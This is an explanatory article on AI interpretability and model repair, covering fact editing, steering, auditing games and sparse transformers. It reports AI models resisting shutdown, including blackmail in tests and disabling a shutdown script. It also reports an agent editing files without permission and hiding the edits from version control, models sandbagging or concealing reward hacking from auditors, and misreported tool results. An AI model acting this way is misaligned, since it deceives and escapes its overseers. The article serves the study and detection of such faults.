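A more serious fault appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely showed the model using tools to act on its own.

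Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios very similar to the tests. This reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much data brought it down to about 1 per cent. A different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

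A low score after such training doesn't prove the fault is gone. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test scenarios may remove only the symptom and make the remaining problem harder to detect. Someone who could read the weights might be able to tell whether the fault was gone, but developers currently depend on testing the model in new situations.

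### Writing one fact into a matrix

Further training is an imprecise way to correct a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more targeted method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It changes one matrix, W, which writes an MLP layer's output to the residual stream.

ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle", are the key, k. The product W·k is the value, which should contain what the model knows about the subject. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, a researcher would:

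1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after various random beginnings, and average the neurons' activations to get the key, k*.
2. Use gradients to search for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k* produces v*.

The third step uses a formula:

W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ·k*)

Here C = K·Kᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. This change disturbs the values of the sampled keys less, in squared error, than any other change that gives k* its new value.

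Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer returns every key unchanged. To give the key (1, 0) the new value (0, 1), the formula sets Λ to (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so it keeps its old value. But the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so its value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

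The choice of C affects which keys suffer. If the sample consists of the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1), C has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0):

| Key | Value before the edit | After, with C as the identity | After, with C from (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
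| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The edit now leaves the value for (1, 1) unchanged, but it completely changes the value for (0, 1), which was missing from the sample. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and edits to them use far larger samples, but an edit can still change the value for a key that the sample doesn't represent.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using 7,500 false facts. After an edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this figure to 40.4 per cent.

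ROME is therefore much more precise than simple fine-tuning, but it changes a matrix of about 10 million weights in GPT-2 XL rather than correcting a single bad one. ROME also depends on a gradient search for v*, unlike Goodfire's hand edit of emoticon predictions. Each edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" may still name the Space Needle as Seattle's landmark.

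### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. This form of activation patching corrupts the subject with noise, then restores activations to see which ones recover the answer. Choosing layers this way and then editing them resembles ordinary debugging, where the programmer finds the faulty line and changes it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit. For 652 facts that GPT-J got right, they compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a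 stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

One caveat is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and measures of success. When Hase and colleagues tried erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it, tracing still explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

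They suggest this is because an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose one layer adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle". If an edit makes a different layer add 10 to the logit of "Paris", the answer changes, even though the weights that favour "Seattle" are still there.

A researcher who finds the source of a wrong answer may therefore not know the best place to repair it. A successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis either, because the edit might have worked in many other places. The study covered only simple facts in small, older models, so locating a fault may be more useful for other kinds of behaviour.

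### Edits in realistic tests

Published success rates for editing are often close to 100 per cent, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this success comes from lenient tests. They edited Llama 2 7B to correct questions it had answered wrongly, then asked it those questions in the normal way. The average success rate across six methods was 38.5 per cent. Success rates for individual methods ranged from 1.2 per cent to 61.1 per cent, with a form of fine-tuning the highest and ROME at 58.5 per cent.

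Earlier tests had helped the models in two ways. If the correct answer was "Horacio Coppola", the test supplied "Horacio" before checking whether the model predicted "Coppola", even if the model would have started with a different name. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid later mistakes. Some edited models gave the right answer and then continued with a wrong one.

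A correct answer may not mean that an edited model has learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated questions. For example, a model edited to name a certain man as a woman's husband shouldn't give his name when asked whom she did not marry. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts, such as linking the subject to the new answer regardless of the rest of the question.

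### Thousands of edits

A developer who maintains a model would need to correct many facts over time, but when Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in succession, average success fell to about 10 per cent. Each edit slightly disturbs other keys, and the damage accumulates. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that repeated edits gradually distort the dominant directions of the weight matrices, on which the model's general abilities depend.

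Newer methods restrict the edits to limit this damage. The best known, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that have no effect on a set of keys to preserve, K₀. If the change is Δ, the condition is

Δ·K₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)·K₀ = W·K₀

In two dimensions, suppose the key to preserve is (0, 1) and the key to edit is (0.6, 0.8). To leave (0, 1) unchanged, the edit can use only the first number, 0.6, so it must be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as large as the smallest unrestricted edit with the same effect on (0.6, 0.8). It also disturbs (1, 0) almost three times as much.

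The guarantee also holds only for keys the method has sampled. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit estimates the safe directions from a limited sample, so the protection is approximate. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measures the resulting knowledge leakage and reduces it by also accounting for previous edits.

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test, with 10,000 edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell to zero on both the edited facts and unrelated ones. The researchers then barred edits from the directions in which the layer's keys vary most, because they believe these directions carry most of the model's factual knowledge. Adding this restriction to AlphaEdit raised success on the edited facts to 77.8 per cent and preserved some accuracy on unrelated facts.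 These results come from the researchers who devised the restriction.

They also found that edits whose keys lie in directions the model uses heavily tend to fail but do little damage, while edits in rarely used directions usually succeed but change more unrelated answers. A fixed limit on the size of edits is therefore too strict for some facts and too loose for others, so the researchers adjust the limit for each edit.

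The usual editing tests can miss severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits with several methods and then gave the models MMLU, a general test with four-choice questions. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to roughly 25 per cent, the level of guessing, even though the models still gave the new answer for every edited fact. For one of the three, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, Anand estimated the statistics the method relies on from a smaller sample than usual, which may have made the result worse.

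MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once across several layers, and a cautious form of fine-tuning both left Qwen's MMLU score nearly intact but caused a less obvious fault. Anand took 174 unedited facts and showed the model passages that contradicted its memory. The original model strongly preferred the passage for some facts and its own answer for others. After the edits, these preferences varied less from fact to fact, with a spread 62 to 64 per cent of the original.

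This made the model worse at choosing between documents. When it could consult a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, its accuracy fell from 59 per cent to 45 per cent after MEMIT and 47 per cent after fine-tuning. Every question came with all three documents, so the drop would probably be smaller in normal use. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on which documents the model preferred, so the fault came from the content of the edits, not just from disturbing the weights.

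### Steering

Developers can also leave the weights alone and change the activations while the model runs. In the simplest form of steering, they add a direction to the residual stream:

new h = h + α·v

Here v is the direction and α is its strength, which is negative when the aim is to suppress something. The direction can come from a difference of means, such as (2, 0) for French in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues contrast this kind of control, which needs no further training, with methods that permanently update weights. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

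Steering is useful for experiments because it is easy to reverse. For example, Anthropic's researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, which exposed misaligned behaviour. But as a repair, steering leaves the fault in the weights, so someone has to apply the correction every time the model runs and choose a strength that works across many different inputs.

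A fixed push also affects inputs that don't need it. In the French example, adding (2, 0) to the French text at (3, 1) gives (5, 1). The two activations now differ by 4, a gap that no text in either language produced. Later layers may respond unpredictably to such activations.

Superposition causes further side effects. In the original pentagon, features 1 and 3 cancel each other, so steering towards one concept can erase another that the model needs.

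### Comparing weights before and after training

Although nobody reads weights while training changes them, researchers can examine the changes afterwards. Subtracting the weights of two separately trained models would be meaningless, but a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights. Each position therefore normally keeps its role, and the difference shows what the further training changed:

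Δ = W_after − W_before

This difference can be much simpler than the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method, makes it the product of two thin matrices, Δ = B·A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but if B has eight columns and A has eight rows, 65,536 numbers determine the change. Each row of A picks out a direction in the incoming activations, and the matching column of B is the direction added to the output in response.

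The ROME example is simpler still, with one row and one column. Its difference is (−1, 1)·(1, 0)ᵀ, which means "when the key (1, 0) is present, remove its old value and add the new one". A person can fully understand this change only because they know what the key and the values stand for. After real fine-tuning, researchers still have to work out what the directions stand for. As with the matrices of an attention head, the individual rows and columns aren't unique, because many pairs of B and A give the same Δ.

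Anand used saved weight differences to look for the source of MEMIT's side effect on Qwen. MEMIT had changed one matrix in each of five layers, so Anand added these changes to the original model in different combinations. Researchers can test the weight changes from fine-tuning in the same way.

| Changes added to the original model | Spread of preferences, compared with the original (%) |
|---|---|
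| All five layers | 62 |
| Any one layer alone | 97 to 103 |
| Any four of the five layers | 79 to 85 |

The cause had to lie in these five matrices, because MEMIT had changed nothing else. But none of the five changes had much effect alone, so testing them one at a time would have made them all seem harmless. Even this much smaller set of weights has to be studied as a whole, and the experiment doesn't show what the five changes compute together.

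## Do these tools find real faults in large models?

Anand knew which edits had damaged the Qwen model and which five matrices they had changed, but someone testing a new model usually doesn't know whether it has a fault. Researchers hold auditing games to find out which methods help in that situation. One team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Because the organisers know the answer, they can compare how often investigators succeed with different tools.

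In a game at Anthropic in 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores without doing what the scores are meant to measure, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. People can therefore uncover a concealed fault in a language model, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

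### A test with 56 models

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. The agent investigates 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had behaved that way. They then gave every model a standing instruction that it was PRISM-4.

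Many of the models revealed their planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. A milder version of this training used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while a stronger version also penalised answers that did. Combining the fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each model and tool, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

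Three of the tools are ways of prompting. Prefilling makes the model continue from an opening the investigator wrote. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text. The researchers also made versions in which a helper model writes many different prompts and returns all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
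|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. Without the helper, however, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

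Another five tools read or changed activations: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same secrecy training, success was about 34 per cent with or without them. On models with the stronger secrecy training, these tools did about 4 percentage points worse on average than chat alone.

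Text completion with the helper found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours planted through documents, but this figure probably overstates how useful the method is for finding real faults. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues a document. Training data wouldn't normally include such documents about a real fault.

The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the stronger secrecy training. Average success on these was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the 12 extra tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which kind of training best represents the faults of future models, so they advise testing tools on models trained in several ways.

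Activation tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had shown active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Prefilling and text completion with the helper each succeeded in 15 runs. The researchers had used this model, along with 11 others, while developing the tools, so the tools may work less well on an unfamiliar model.

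None of the activation tools helped find another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. When user sampling had the model write users' messages, many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

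### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found several reasons for it.

The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

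Other tools distracted investigators from better lines of inquiry. Petri's transcripts came from a standard set of scenarios, many about sabotage. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have.

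The investigator also had trouble turning correct evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. It made similar mistakes with evidence from prompting. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and the investigator interpreted this as sycophancy.

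Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools. The planted faults may be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that researchers can read from the activations. The scoring was also generous, since the investigator needed only one correct guess out of ten and lost nothing for the other nine. A developer with a list of ten suspected faults would have to check them all.

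### Telling sandbagging from weakness

In 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a game in which false alarms did count. The fault to be found was sandbagging, in which a model hides its true capabilities. A model that sandbagged in safety tests could seem less dangerous than it is.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated it on many tasks unless the prompt started with a password. Oak did so only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation.

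The other three models did not sandbag. The red team gave two of them distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training them. It judged only one of the five correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was fit to deploy.

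Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 instead of 11, and the weaker model answered 6 with a similar explanation. An automated reader of transcripts flagged Baobab's accuracy on difficult science questions as suspicious because it was 49.9 per cent, almost exactly half. The blue team also tried prompts designed to improve performance, but these often helped the harmless models as much as Cedar.

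The best evidence came from linear probes. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. The probe gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks. Analysis after the game showed that the scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct.

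But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, so the probes were of limited use even when they gave the right answer. Double negatives also raised the probes' scores, as the red team had hoped, and the probes for Oak didn't work.

In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much the fine-tuned model's score improved. Cedar's scores rose above the level that the password unlocked, and the team correctly identified it. Maple's estimated chance of sandbagging fell from 91 to 49 per cent, which counted as clearing it. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises and wrongly cleared it too. Overall, the team made two correct judgements out of five.

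After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Training can also improve a harmless model. Baobab, which was harmless, gained 10 points on the science questions, and this looked like further evidence against it.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this training to remove possible sandbagging rather than relying on it for detection. They caution that performance locked behind a password may be easier to restore than performance a model withholds for its own reasons. The game had only one blue team, so it can't provide an error rate for any of the methods.

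### Tracing misaligned answers at OpenAI

A developer who has already noticed a fault has an easier task. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) examines two OpenAI models with known faults. The first was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

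In both cases, they collected prompts that sometimes led to a good answer and sometimes to a bad one. They then estimated how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributed to each answer:

contribution = −(g·d) · ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the list of activations at a token of the prompt, ā is its average over many other prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activations. The formula, a form of attribution patching, estimates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average level.

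The researchers averaged this score over the prompt, then subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. Suppose a feature for medical topics contributes 0.5 to both answers, for a difference of 0. A feature that contributes 0.4 to the bad answer and −0.1 to the good one has a difference of 0.5, so it ranks higher. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common. The method also requires only the faulty model, whereas OpenAI's earlier method compared a good model with a bad one to find the features whose activity had changed most.

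For emergent misalignment, the researchers used 35 pairs of answers. Many of the top features were associated with words such as "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". To check whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them in the faulty model and strengthened them in a well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. Compared with the earlier method, more of the top 100 features could change the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

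A second investigation used 148 pairs to look for the cause of the unwanted endorsements. The same feature ranked first in both investigations. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and unwanted endorsement by 40 per cent, the largest effects of any feature tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature because it made the model write aggressive and extreme text.

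Few people would have guessed that these two faults shared a feature, so the result supports using sparse autoencoders for discovery. But the researchers needed dozens of examples of each fault to start. The feature also doesn't explain why training on bad health advice makes a model provocative in general.

Features that become less active can matter as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several were related to the role of a helpful assistant, and tests linked them causally to good behaviour.

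### Investigations before release

Developers now use some of these tools when they assess a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports experiments in using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate the model's behaviour. It includes case studies of the model misreporting results from tools it had called and unexpectedly switching languages.

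Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed more worrying behaviour. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, they broke a rule and then covered it up, Huang reports in the newsletter *Agentic AI*. One found a way to edit files without permission, then altered the version-control software so that the edits wouldn't appear in the project's history. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds a case in which the model was supposed to end one evaluation job but shut down others as well.

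When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations during such incidents, they found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses of the later Claude Mythos 5 indicate that, when the model takes some reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive.

This matters for diagnosis, because a model that misunderstands a rule needs a different repair from one that recognises the rule and breaks it. However, an active concealment feature doesn't prove that the model intends to conceal something, because the feature may also respond to a description of concealment in the model's own reasoning. This is a version of the text inversion problem that affects activation oracles. In the cases Huang describes, the features confirmed what the behaviour had already suggested.

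A developer has to apply the tools more widely to find faults that nobody has noticed. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by monitoring the model's activations across many transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.

Developers can sometimes find the cause of a fault without examining activations. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, so the apparent resistance was due to a conflict between two instructions.

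### What should interpretability research aim for?

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind think researchers should judge methods by their results on practical tasks, partly because they believe they misjudged their own progress. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how accurately these reconstructed activations with a given number of features. But they couldn't say what practical difference a slightly smaller reconstruction error would make. They learned more by trying to detect harmful requests, a task on which an ordinary probe did better than sparse autoencoders.

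The team therefore recommends choosing a proxy task (an objective test that stands in for the real goal) and trying the simplest methods first. For its own projects, it aims to find out within two weeks whether an approach is promising.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* counters that if interpretability has to compete with black-box methods, the work that survives will be what scores well on the chosen measure rather than what produces understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace their statements to specific parts of an activation.

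The DeepMind team accepts part of this criticism. It warns that a lie detector could pass a test by recognising only explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. But it argues that a proxy task can also test understanding, and gives the auditing game with a hidden objective as an example.

Another objection is that nobody can plan a major discovery by starting from its uses. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

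*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of explaining models completely, mainly because future models may be very different from current ones. A programmer can sometimes fix software by changing settings until it works, but won't know when the fix might fail. Someone who understands why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting which changes to a model would break it.

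A commenter also argued that if developers keep adjusting a model until a detector finds nothing wrong, they may only have made the fault harder to detect. The commenter thought a fuller explanation could let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder for a model to evade.

The main reply is that a complete explanation may be impossible. The commenter who said one was out of reach for even a single question also doubted that approximate explanations would be much more reliable than practical methods. Self-repair and attention heads that work against the correct answer make it hard to rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere. ARC's unfinished work on AlgZoo also shows that a strict standard is hard to meet, even for models with only a few hundred weights.

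*An Ambitious Vision* concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. Its author therefore wants to work up to those tests through gradually harder ones, which would at least make progress measurable. The DeepMind team doesn't want such work to stop either, and says it would welcome a complex method that was shown to work. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how many researchers should pursue each goal.

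Some sceptics expect little from studying either weights or activations. They argue that training leaves traces of the world throughout a network, and that there is no reason for these traces to be concentrated in one place. They would rather study the data and rewards that shaped the model. The goblin fault in ChatGPT supports their view, because OpenAI traced it to a reward.

A concept can be spread over thousands of weights and still have a simple description in another basis. For example, researchers found a gender feature in a small language model, and removing it changes the probabilities of pronouns. A model's outputs can be misleading. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answers alone showed no fault to trace back to the training data.

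## Are weights becoming readable after all?

Researchers are trying to make weights readable in two ways. One is to train a new model whose weights are mostly zero, so that few connections need explaining. The other is to split an existing model's weights into simpler parts. Both have advanced quickly since late 2025, but almost entirely on models far smaller than the ones people use.

### Training with mostly zero weights

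OpenAI researchers took the first route in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with the usual algorithm, except that after each update they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. Each model starts dense, and the share of weights kept shrinks gradually during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

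A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's numbers, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The zeros also rule out many of the ways to rewrite the weights without changing the outputs. Suppose a layer has the weights 3 and 0 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. If its inputs are rotated by 53 degrees, as in the earlier example, it needs 1.8 and 2.4 in the top row and −1.6 and 1.2 in the bottom row to give the same outputs. An ordinary model could use either set, but the rule favours the one with zeros.

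To test whether sparse models are easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a program. For each task, an algorithm pruned the model to the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The algorithm could remove single neurons, or single numbers that a layer reads or writes, by fixing them at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

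### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a string (a piece of text inside a program) with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
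2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. This makes the matching mark more likely.

A person can follow every step of this computation from input to output. Interpreting each such circuit took a researcher about a day. This circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its neurons and attention channels have to the rest of the network, so the explanation doesn't cover the other 32. Some of the nodes also respond to unrelated things in ordinary code.

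The researchers used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

With made-up numbers, one opening bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the cases. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also got the sparse model to add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

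This is good evidence that the explanation is right, because the predictions were about new inputs and the full model rather than the pruned circuit. However, the six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task to guide them.

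### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Some of this is avoidable. For example, the current training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. But the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

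Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits. But the researchers have not yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also acknowledge that large models may perform complicated tasks in ways that have no simple description.

To study existing models, they propose training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention and MLP layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The pair is trained to make the dense model's predictions even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through.

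The researchers tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The test also changed only the dense model's activations, not its weights.

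### Machine-written explanations of single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests whether individual weights have a meaning across all the text a model was trained on. A language model writes a short explanation of when a weight matters, and an automatic procedure checks the explanation on new text.

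In two sparse models, 17 to 35 per cent of the non-zero weights had an explanation that passed this test, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes single weights easier to interpret, and a machine can explain some weights even in a dense model. But most weights in all four models had no explanation that passed.

The explanations are also far from an account of the whole model. If 5 per cent of the weights in Llama 3 8B had an explanation, there would be 400 million to read. Someone who knew when each of those weights mattered would still have to work out what they computed together.

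### Circuits that the model does not use

A researcher on a fellowship at Anthropic repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple English stories. As before, sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked understandable. But several tests suggested that the pruned circuits did not always match what the models were doing.

One task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher then replaced this task with a nonsense version, in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for similar performance.

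Pruning can do this because it chooses which nodes to remove based on the answers the remaining nodes produce. If two nodes normally cancel each other out, for example, removing one creates an effect that the complete model doesn't have. In one circuit, a node that responded to men's names in the original model responded to women's names after pruning.

Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her". The pronoun should match the first name, but in the examples used for pruning the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The complete model was right 81 per cent of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on that shortcut. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 attempts reached the target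 loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when the genders matched, which means they used the shortcut.

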